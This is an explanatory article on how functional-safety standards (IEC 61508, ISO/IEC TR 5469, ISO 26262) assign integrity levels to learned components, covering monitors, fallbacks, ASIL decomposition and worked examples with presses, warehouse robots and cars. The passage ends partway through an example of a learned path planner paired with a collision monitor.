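# Integrity levels for learned components in layered safety architectures

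## Integrity levels and why learned components do not fit them

An integrity level is a grade that sets how reliably a safety function must work and how rigorous the evidence for it must be. The best-known scale is the safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest. Road vehicles have their own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and aviation has the development assurance level (DAL).

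Engineers developed these scales for parts that people build to an explicit specification, such as relays, valves, circuit boards and, later, code. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on data, and engineers can rarely produce the evidence that the higher grades require for it. Those who want to use one anyway tend to surround it with simpler parts for which they can produce that evidence.

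The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

### A press and a light curtain

In a mechanical press, a heavy slide comes down on a die to stamp sheet metal that an operator feeds in by hand. The moving slide is a hazard, a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so someone has to decide what is tolerable before anyone can call the press safe. These definitions come from IEC 61508 and are repeated in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report's text.

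IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first (for instance, a die opening too narrow for a hand), then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Integrity levels apply to the second step. The protective device on this press is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, a controller releases the clutch and applies the brake. This is a safety function, meaning that it achieves or maintains a safe state (here, the slide at rest) for one specific hazardous event.

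The press is an easy case because a spring-loaded brake holds the slide when the power is cut. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, quotes a note from the standard that some safe states exist only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. An aeroplane in cruise has no safe "off" state, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway has only a poor one. This difference matters a great deal for learned components, because a fallback needs a safe state to bring the equipment to.

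A light curtain can also work perfectly and fail to protect anyone. Suppose the slide needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the installer has mounted the beams 10 centimetres from the die. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers 48 centimetres in that time, so it arrives first, with every part in good order. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, writes the general relation as a subtraction:

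actual risk reduction = reduction from a failure-free function − loss when it fails to operate − new risk when it operates wrongly

Fowler criticises safety practice in rail and air traffic management for concentrating on failures and neglecting the first term, which depends on what the function does and how well it does it. The same neglect would be harmful with a learned component, because reliable hardware cannot help a detector recognise a person in a wheelchair if it has never learned to do so.

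### Random and systematic failures

The relay that cuts power to the clutch may weld shut. This is a random hardware failure, which the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs defines as one that occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation of the component. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but a manufacturer with thousands in service can estimate a failure rate that engineers can use in calculations. If a single channel is tested every τ hours and has a rate λ of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λτ/2. With one such failure per million hours and a test once a year, the PFD is about 0.0044. Adding a second relay in series lowers the PFD, provided the two do not fail from the same cause.

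Now suppose the controller ignores the curtain while the slide is rising, which is harmless, but the programmer has entered the wrong angle for the end of that interval. The controller then also ignores the curtain for the first moments of every downstroke. Every press with this software has the flaw, and a second identical controller would share it. The standard defines this as a systematic failure, one that is related deterministically to a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. The failure does not depend on wear and occurs every time a hand enters during those moments, but at no other time.

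Before programmable systems, functional safety dealt mostly with random hardware failures. Software shifted attention to systematic failures, which are hard to measure.

One could try to measure the failure rate by running the software and counting failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Ruling out a rate above 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years for one machine. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives the same number of hours for SIL 4. A fleet of 10,000 machines would accumulate those hours in about three and a half years, if nobody changed the software and the conditions of use stayed representative. The paper's figure for SIL 1 is 3 × 10⁶ hours, more than three centuries of operation for one machine. That is ten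 times what the same calculation gives for the upper edge of the SIL 1 band.

IEC took another approach in the draft third edition of Part 1 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets a developer claim the numerical target for a safety function after meeting all the requirements of the standard. For software, those requirements concern how it is developed. The companion draft on software (IEC, 2025) lists them by phase, covering the safety requirements specification, architecture, detailed design, coding, module tests, integration tests and verification, with tables for choosing techniques. The near-final version (IEC, 2026) adds a table of management activities that continue throughout the software's life, including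 traceability, the record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

So a SIL 3 claim for a piece of code is mostly a claim about how people wrote and checked it. Nobody has watched it run for tens of millions of hours. The link between the number and the process is a convention, which IEC attributes to industry experience and judgement. This is reasonable given the alternative, but anyone who multiplies such numbers together should remember that they come from a convention.

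### The SIL tables

IEC 61508 has two tables of targets, and Fowler prints them side by side.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

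Which column applies depends on how often the function is needed. Under the current rule, given in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a function that acts only on demand is in low demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if they come more often. A function that keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode, which uses the same per-hour column as high demand mode. An older definition in Electropedia's *mode of operation (SIL)* also requires that demands in low demand mode come no more than twice as often as the proof tests that expose hidden faults.

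A pressure trip on a chemical reactor is a typical low-demand function. The required PFD is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate (h/d in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*). If the pressure runs away once in ten years and the plant's operator will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, the trip may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is a PFD of 0.0005, in the SIL 3 band.

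The light curtain on a hand-fed press is different, since a hand goes in every few seconds. Any dangerous fault will lead to an accident almost at once, so the rate of dangerous faults is roughly the rate of accidents, and the per-hour column is the right one. The two columns agree where they meet, at one demand a year. A year has a little under 10,000 hours, so a PFD of 0.01 at that demand rate gives roughly 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour.

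The lower limits of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are also the lowest targets IEC accepts for a single safety system of any real complexity, because it considers them the best such systems can achieve at present. A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a component by itself. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 3 controller" means only that the controller is fit for use in a SIL 3 function.

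### What a learned component lacks

A hand-written rule for emergency braking might apply the brakes when the distance to an obstacle falls below vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time of the brakes and a the deceleration they can deliver. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the threshold is 26.25 metres. A reviewer can read the requirement, find the line of code that implements it, and test it at 26.2 and 26.3 metres. The rule can still be wrong, because 6 metres per second squared is far too high for ice, but that assumption is written down where a reviewer can challenge it.

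The rule needs a distance to an obstacle, and in a modern car that may come from a neural network that looks for pedestrians. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague to be a specification in the sense of IEC 61508, which would have to define which arrays of pixels count as a pedestrian. It would have to include a person behind a pram or in a carnival costume and exclude a person pictured on a poster. If anybody could write that down, there would be little reason to train a network. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) call this absence of a concrete relation between input and output the "semantic gap". They are concerned with the homologation, or official approval, of safety components for machinery.

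Learned components also lack traceability. In conventional development, each requirement can be traced to an identifiable piece of hardware or software. Locherer and colleagues point out that one behaviour of a network cannot be separated from the rest. No group of weights handles wheelchairs, for example, so a reviewer has nothing to inspect, and an engineer who retrains the network to fix its handling of wheelchairs may disturb its handling of bicycles.

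Test coverage also loses its meaning. For ordinary code, it measures the share of statements or branches that the tests have run, so a low figure means that much of the code is untested. A typical network runs nearly all of its code on every image, so a tester learns almost nothing from high coverage. The natural substitute is coverage of situations, but that requires a list of the situations that matter, which is the missing specification again. Training makes this worse. Many accidents happen in rare cases, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that as common cases accumulate, they steer a model away from "less frequent, but still real, behaviours".

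These problems arise when a learned component's parameters hold the safety-relevant knowledge and are too complex for anyone to analyse. The libraries that multiply the weights are ordinary software, and developers can review them as such. If a model is simple enough, such as a linear function, engineers can also examine the learned parameters after training and justify each one.

Another approach is to measure how often a learned component fails instead of relying on evidence about its development process. Braband and Schäbe argue that conventional software counts as deterministic and has only systematic errors, whereas a learned model is a statistical fit and will fail with some probability. They would treat those errors like random hardware failures and count them toward the limit in the SIL table.

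The idea is appealingly candid, but the required failure rates are hard to demonstrate. A detector using a camera at ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every missed frame were dangerous, a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would allow about 3 × 10⁻¹² per frame, far lower than any collection of test images could demonstrate. However, a car does not need to detect a pedestrian in every frame. If the detector misses one frame in a hundred, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing five in a row is 10⁻¹⁰.

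Misses in successive images of the same pedestrian are not independent, because the clothing and lighting stay the same. With its weights fixed, a network makes the same mistake every time it is given the same image, which is by definition a systematic failure. The randomness lies in which scenes it encounters on the road. An error rate from testing therefore holds only for conditions like those in the test data, and Braband and Schäbe insist that the data be representative. Their proposal requires proof about the data instead of the code, which is not much easier to provide. Locherer and colleagues suggest counting runs of misses in service and treating five successive failures to detect a person as a possible sign that the safety argument no longer holds.

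### Layers around the learned component

The usual solution is to require high integrity from the parts around the learned component rather than from the component itself. The learned component turns sensor readings into brake and steering commands, and it drives nearly all the time. A fallback runs on a parallel path from the sensors. It is a simple controller that can do little except bring the vehicle to a safe state. A switch connects one path or the other to the brakes and steering. A monitor reads the learned component's commands, and preferably some sensors of its own, and switches to the fallback when a command breaks a rule such as the braking distance above. The monitor, switch and fallback carry the high integrity level, and the learned component carries a low one or none. The Simplex architecture is a well-studied form of this arrangement.

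This arrangement is attractive because the parts that need rigorous evidence are now parts for which people know how to produce it. It is less clear how much protection those parts give. Suppose the learned component issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours of driving. To keep accidents below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor and fallback together may let through no more than one such command in 10,000. In round-the-clock service, the monitor would face nearly nine dangerous commands a year. That makes it a high-demand function, so the more forgiving intuition about a trip that sits idle for a decade does not apply.

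Careful development can make the monitor's code follow its rule, but it cannot ensure that the rule catches the commands that matter. A braking rule that relies on the same detector as the system it monitors will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions. A human supervisor can also add risks. In the text's example, a driver who cannot see black ice does not understand why the automated system is going so slowly, and takes over. This is Fowler's third term, the new risk from a protective layer that acts wrongly, which also covers a monitor that brakes hard for a shadow.

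The evidence therefore has to show how much integrity the outer layers can supply when very little can be demonstrated for the learned component inside them.

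## What general industrial standards prescribe

IEC 61508 has one rule for achieving a higher integrity level by combining elements with lower levels. Under this rule, a learned component counts for almost nothing toward the higher level, so later work on AI in industrial safety has focused on what such a component may do in a safety system and what safeguards it needs around it.

### The N+1 rule

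The rule uses systematic capability (SC), a grade from SC 1 to SC 4 that expresses how confident engineers can be that an element's systematic faults are controlled as well as the SIL of the same number requires. Unlike a SIL, an SC applies to a single element, such as a controller or a software module, so the correct term for the supplier's "SIL 3 controller" is an SC 3 controller.

Under Part 2 of the 2010 edition, a designer may count two elements of capability N as N+1 if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one can defeat the safety function only when the other also has a systematic fault. On the mechanical press, two SC 2 controllers from different manufacturers could form an SC 3 pair, with each reading the light curtain and either able to release the clutch. If one programmer has entered the wrong angle, the other controller still stops the slide.

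A designer may combine controllers to reach a higher SC only once. Four SC 1 controllers can form two SC 2 pairs, but those pairs cannot then combine to reach SC 3. Without this limit, a manufacturer could reach SC 4 by combining enough cheap controllers.

Elements are "sufficiently independent" if an analysis of common-cause failures has shown that interference between them, or between them and their environment, is unlikely enough for the SIL of the function. The credit of one SIL step is modest, because a step is a factor of ten, whereas two fully independent channels that each fail on one demand in 100 would fail together on one in 10,000, a factor of 100. The rule covers only systematic faults, so the hardware still has to meet its own target for random failures.

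The lowest value of N is 1, which is a problem for learned components. If nobody can show that a neural network meets SC 1, pairing it with an SC 2 controller gives SC 2, the same as the controller alone. A designer cannot claim any capability for two such networks combined. The conventional parts must therefore supply the whole level unless someone finds a way to give the network its own SC rating.

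### The entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 has a table that rates software architecture techniques at each SIL. It lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" with no recommendation for or against at SIL 1, and as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but must justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

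Part 7 describes the technique in this row as software that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them and supports maintenance while the equipment is running. Engineers would derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. This sounds like an expert system, the hand-written kind of AI that was common when IEC drafted the first edition in the 1990s. A neural network that detects people in camera images does not correct faults, so on a strict reading the row does not cover it. Even so, engineers often read the row as applying to AI in general. The chipmaker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, for example, summarises it as advice against using AI at any level above SIL 1.

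Even so, the network cannot be used freely in a SIL 3 function. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, also read the row as being about fault correction, and they attribute the rating to "dynamic reconfiguration", software that changes its own structure while running. In their view, current standards forbid or strongly discourage safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour, designs with an explicit probability of failing to meet a requirement, and repeated learning.

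The objection to learning is the best supported, because dynamic reconfiguration has its own row. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, both rows are under review for future editions. The text treats a robot adjusting its own weights during operation as dynamic reconfiguration, but not regular updates that go through a managed process. A network with fixed weights avoids the objection, but it must still satisfy all the rows on specification, traceability and testing, which is much harder.

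*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap in the standards that developers have to fill with alternative safety arguments. It notes that UK practice allows an argument from first principles where no recognised code of practice exists. The railway software standard is more explicit and lists AI and machine learning by name in a table. According to *Railway Applications*, the standard's working group plans an amendment to clarify that this table is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

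### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report and contains no binding requirements, but it has the most complete scheme so far for deciding where AI may be used in a safety system. It sorts each use by the AI's role (usage level) and by how far known methods can assure the technology (class).

In Class I, developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards do not fully cover it, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, developers cannot identify such methods either. The Bureau of Indian Standards text combines the two axes as follows.

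| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, as in diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
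| B1 | Serves only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| B2 | Serves only during development, with no automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known |
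| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, all learning must take place offline, during development. A system may keep learning in service only at level D. Level D is also the only level that allows Class III technology, because the safety argument there rests on the barrier between the AI and the safety function. The text's examples of such a barrier are a sandbox and a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer apart.

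A single component can contain elements of different classes. The libraries that run a network can be Class I. A learned model can also be Class I if it is simple enough to check parameter by parameter, but a deep network is more likely to be Class II or III.

Under TR 5469's procedure for Class II, the developer divides the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training), and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer lists desirable properties, such as robustness to small changes in the image, then breaks each property into more detailed topics, identifies methods that address them, and sets acceptance criteria. An overall argument has to connect those criteria to the tolerable risk.

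The line between Class II and Class III depends on whether the listed methods are good enough, and TR 5469 has no test for that. The definition of Class II refers to the *necessary* risk reduction, so the same network could reasonably be Class II in a SIL 1 function and Class III in a SIL 3 function. But the table does not mention SILs, which makes it easy for a developer to argue for the more convenient class.

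### One warehouse robot, classified three ways

TR 5469 includes a worked example of a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Its safety functions include an emergency stop, a speed limit and a protective stop, which halts the robot when something gets too close. Navigation and communication with the fleet manager run in a separate domain, which the example assumes is isolated from the safety domain.

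Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to every point in the image. Conventional software turns the result into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a violation and sends a stop signal to the motor if it finds one. This use of the network is level A1 because the stop depends on the network's output and no person intervenes, even though the network only measures depth.

The drafters put the network in Class II because they could identify methods for every property on their list, including behaviour in a warehouse unlike those in the training data. For verification, they ask what counts as a correct depth image, over what range of inputs to assess it, and when to stop testing. The compliance criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. The example shows how to organise the evidence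 for an A1 network, but it gives no failure rate or SIL and does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

Suppose that conventional sensors trigger the stop, and a network only watches their signals for signs of a dirty lens or a loose mounting. This is level A2. The drafters add that the assessment can change with the importance of the diagnosis. For example, sensors with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous hardware failures per hour are in the SIL 2 band. If the network catches nine in ten of those failures in time, the remaining rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the SIL 3 band. The safety case would then depend on the network for one full SIL, even though the network only diagnoses faults. If the safety case takes no credit for the network's warnings, a missed fault matters much less.

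A robot can have both a network that plans its routes and a conventional safety stop. The stop uses a laser scanner with its own certified controller to halt the robot for any object in its path, whatever route the network has chosen. Level D seems the obvious choice for the network, since it has no connection through which it could disable the stop.

However, the drafters' example for level C supports the opposite conclusion. It is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system, and a route planner changes that rate when it chooses between an empty corridor and a crowded aisle. More demands also mean more situations that the stop cannot handle. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop. It will hit a worker who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, even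 if the scanner and brakes work perfectly. A planner that often routes the robot through narrow aisles at the change of shift will produce more such encounters.

A sandbox does not prevent this, because the planner acts through the warehouse. If the safety domain independently limits the robot to 1 metre per second near racks, the robot stops in 0.45 metres and the planner can no longer cause this particular accident. The case for level D therefore has to cover how the planner can affect the robot's surroundings as well as its software. Otherwise the planner belongs in level C, where a Class III network has no accepted route.

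### Architectures for containing a learned component

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three architectures that can limit the harm from a learned component. A designer may use one of them or several together.

A monitor looks for signs of a fault and hands control to a simpler backup, which may just cut the power. It can check the network's inputs, outputs or internal state. An input monitor looks for data unlike the training data, such as images of fog in a cold store when all the training images came from dry halls. Simple limits on each input often miss such data, because an image of an unfamiliar scene can still have normal brightness and contrast. An output monitor compares the result with a known boundary or with another model. Monitors of internal state use neuron activations or estimates of uncertainty, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that classifiers "often fail silently"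 by giving wrong answers with high confidence.

For each monitor, developers are to consider which faults it detects, how those faults appear at runtime, how well it performs and what intervention follows. The monitor must also detect faults early enough for the backup to reach a safe state. If a robot is moving towards a rack at 2 metres per second, detecting a fault half a metre away is too late. The monitor may itself be a learned component, but developers then have to justify its independence from the component it monitors.

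*Supervision by constraints.* A conventional function keeps the learned component within a safe envelope, rather than intervening only when something goes wrong. The simplest version puts fixed limits on the output. A cap of half a metre per second would make the warehouse robot fairly safe, but so slow that it would be nearly useless. The drafters note more generally that if the limits are too simple, the component merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour and there is no longer a reason to use AI.

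Fixed output limits also work poorly for equipment with inertia, because a command that is harmless in one state is dangerous in another. The envelope must therefore depend on the state. For the robot, it could allow any speed from which the brakes can still stop it before the nearest obstacle, so 2 metres per second is acceptable with 1.4 metres of clear floor ahead but not with one metre. TR 5469 refers to barrier functions, a tool from control theory for defining such a set of states and keeping the system inside it. These sets tend to be conservative and do not by themselves return the robot to a safer state, so TR 5469 suggests using them to trigger a conventional stabilising controller.

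In *redundancy with diversity*, several learned models do the same job, and a voter or averaging step combines their outputs. Copies of one network would make the same mistakes, so developers should vary the teams, the labelling rules, the formulation of the problem, the training data, the sensors, the hardware or the type of model. This resembles the N+1 rule, but TR 5469 grants no such credit for it. It accepts an argument that common-cause failures are absent if verification and simulation support that argument. This is weak support for a high level, because two networks can agree on every simulated person and still both fail to detect someone in a reflective suit if the simulator's developers did not think of reflective suits.

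The same clause covers statistical evaluation. For a given distribution of inputs, developers can put a confidence limit on a network's error rate, but not a hard upper bound. They can also include rare but harmful events more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to the risk. This helps test cases like the person on the floor, but only if someone has thought to include them.

### A monitor that takes over the whole level

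Morikawa and Matsubara had proposed a more direct way of assigning the levels four years earlier. They start with a learned component to which the risk analysis has already assigned a SIL. The designer adds an external monitor that checks the component's output or the feedback from the motors. When the monitor detects danger, it stops the component or substitutes a predetermined safe value.

The designer then analyses how a single cause could disable both parts and how a failure in one could spread to the other, and removes the causes. Morikawa and Matsubara propose then developing the monitor to the SIL originally assigned to the learned component, and treating the learned component as not safety-related. In TR 5469's terms, the learned component moves from level A1 to level C or D.

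The N+1 rule does not apply here. The monitor alone must meet the full SIL, and the network gets no credit for being right nearly all the time. This avoids having to decide what SIL the network deserves, but it means that the monitor must be able to perform the safety function without the network's help. On the warehouse robot it can, because stopping for every object is acceptable and a laser scanner can detect objects without recognising people. A car on a motorway cannot brake for every plastic bag. If its monitor has to tell a bag from a child, it needs something very like the network it was supposed to replace, and the SIL then applies to another learned component.

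The paper has four other concepts, most of them for cases where no monitor is assigned the integrity level. One uses at least three redundant learned components. ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as a "safe fault" that needs no further measures, and Morikawa and Matsubara think simultaneous wrong outputs from three different networks might also qualify. They concede that each network may still need safeguards against systematic failures at the original SIL, which would remove much of the benefit. The analogy also assumes that the networks fail independently, which is its most doubtful assumption.

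Their remaining concepts are to assess the development process, measure the rate of dangerous failures, and rely on a record of successful use. For the first, they rated how well four explanation techniques support the main activities of safety development, including requirements, consistency checks and white-box testing. None fully supported any activity. LIME, which explains individual outputs, partly helped with testing, and CORELS, which learns readable lists of rules, partly helped with three activities. These ratings are two researchers' judgement from 2020, but they suggest why the monitor looked like the most practical choice.

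### The next editions

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The important change is in Part 1, because a technical specification can contain requirements that an assessor checks, while TR 5469 only describes what developers might do. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing the series. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing and verifying safety functions.

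ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as a project in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project record. A specification at that stage must go through another ballot before publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along in development. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, before the vote that closed in November. The table row on AI in the 2010 edition remains in force until the new edition is published.

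The 2025 drafts show how IEC intends to handle AI. The draft of Part 4 defines "software technology classes", IEC's term for the classes of TR 5469. Under the draft scope of Part 1, the standard applies without additions to Class I software, and to Class II software together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. For Class III, IEC states only that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs the software. IEC lists all three classes in one garbled line of the draft scope of Part 3, so it is unclear whether that part covers Class III software.

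According to its foreword, the Part 3 draft limits its requirements on AI to references, in the scope, to external guidance. Taken literally, this excludes the old row on fault correction. Removing that row would end the argument over whether "not recommended" covers neural networks, but would not add any method for assuring them.

Some other changes may matter more to anyone building layers around a learned component. IEC's new edition of Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions, which bear directly on whether a monitor is independent and how much credit it should get. New requirements in Part 3 for offline support tools could affect AI that helps write or test safety software (levels B1 and B2). According to the draft foreword, the rules for combining software elements will also be clearer.

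If the third edition appears on schedule, it could refer developers of Class II networks to TS 22440 for the missing requirements before ISO and IEC have finished writing them.

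## What road vehicle standards prescribe

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It lets designers split a safety requirement more freely than the N+1 rule does, and one permitted split gives the full integrity level to one part and none to the other. That split resembles the arrangement Morikawa and Matsubara proposed for industry, and it is the most obvious way to include a learned component in a function whose failure can kill people.

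### From a hazard to an ASIL

Analysts start with a possible vehicle malfunction, such as braking fully on a motorway for no reason, and rate it on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and depends on what share of drivers, or other people at risk, could still prevent the harm. C3 means fewer than 90% of them could.

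EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives the formula "ASIL = Exposure x Severity x Controllability", which nobody should use for arithmetic. ISO 26262 has a lookup table, and the easiest way to remember it is to *add* the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, which requires ordinary quality management and no safety measures under the standard. At severity S3, the table looks like this:

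| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour (36 metres per second) brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind can brake equally hard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, they need a gap of 54 metres to avoid a collision. Many people follow one second behind, which is 36 metres. The driver in front cannot release the brakes, so C3 is a reasonable rating for controllability. A lorry might be following instead of a car, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on motorways with traffic behind them, so exposure is E4. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

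Another team might decide that close following takes up only 5% of driving time, which would lower exposure to E3 and the hazard to ASIL C. Designers can also change the hazard itself. If an independent limiter releases the brakes after half a second, the car loses only about 16 kilometres an hour. An analyst might then justify S1, for light or moderate injuries, which would bring the total to 8 and the hazard to ASIL B. An automated car with nobody ready to take over has less room for such reductions, because only people outside the car can control the outcome.

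The analysts then write a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall not brake hard without cause", and give it the ASIL of the hazard. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits that ASIL. If a requirement serves several goals, it takes the highest of their ASILs, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. The ASIL determines which methods developers should use. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of independent parallel redundancy in software, which the standard highly recommends at ASIL D, recommends at C, and neither recommends nor discourages at A and B.

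### The permitted splits

ISO 26262 calls its splitting rule ASIL decomposition. It allows these combinations:

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, the two levels in every split add up to the original level. This is only a mnemonic, and the numbers don't represent probabilities.

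In B(D), B is the level to which engineers develop the part against systematic failures, and D is the ASIL of the original safety goal. Engineers keep the D because they must still integrate the parts and review the safety work to that level.

A designer may also split a part again. C(D) can become B(D) and A(D), so a requirement at ASIL D could in principle end up on four parts at A(D), provided all four are independent. IEC 61508, by contrast, allows a designer to use the N+1 rule only once.

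A designer can use decomposition to lower the parts' ASILs only if each part can satisfy the original requirement by itself and the parts are sufficiently independent. A camera that finds pedestrians by day and an infrared sensor that finds them by night do not meet the first condition, because neither can find pedestrians both day and night by itself.

People also combine ASILs incorrectly when applying decomposition. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a runtime monitor for AI components and suggests pairing a hard-to-verify component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to, for example, ASIL B, plus a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. The paper says this "aligns perfectly" with decomposition, but a monitor at ASIL B(D) needs a partner at ASIL B(D), so the AI component would itself have to reach ASIL B. If its developers can claim only QM, the monitor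 has to reach ASIL D.

Nobody has an accepted way to bring a large neural network up to even ASIL A under the software part of ISO 26262. The obstacles are specification, traceability and coverage, as they are under IEC 61508. So for most learned components, the last split in each row is the only realistic one.

### Independence and hardware targets

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* gives the rules for decomposition and for the dependent failure analysis that must support it. As in industry, analysts look for common causes and for failures that could spread. They check power supplies, clocks, sensors, communication lines, heat, vibration, shared code libraries and development tools. If a QM part runs on the same computer as an ASIL D part, they must also show that the QM part cannot overwrite the ASIL D part's memory or take its processor time.

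If the two parts cannot be shown to be sufficiently independent, both keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The paper also proposes extending the analysis from faults to the limits of sensors and perception algorithms. This is sensible for automated driving, because a camera and a laser scanner with separate power supplies and software can pass the usual analysis and still both fail in the same fog.

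*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the vehicle does some of this analysis while running. It checks that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse before it combines their lower-ASIL signals. This might help when owners add components after purchase, but a vehicle can only check for the common causes of failure that its designers thought of.

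Decomposition does not relax the targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that violate the safety goal, counted over all the hardware involved. Suppose two channels each have a hidden dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, fifty times the target. Over a vehicle life of 10,000 hours, each has a 0.5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.000025, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on average, well within the target. This calculation already includes the benefit of the second channel, so relaxing the target because there are two channels would count that benefit twice.

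QM(D) still leaves requirements on the underlying chip. In FS Micro's *Article #56*, a microcontroller has a requirement at QM(D). The safety requirements on its software disappear, but the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures remain.

### A learned planner with a collision monitor

For example, an automated car may use a neural network to plan its path and speed, with the safety goal that the car must not drive into an obstacle. Its developers could treat the planner as QM(D) and add a conventional collision monitor at D(D).

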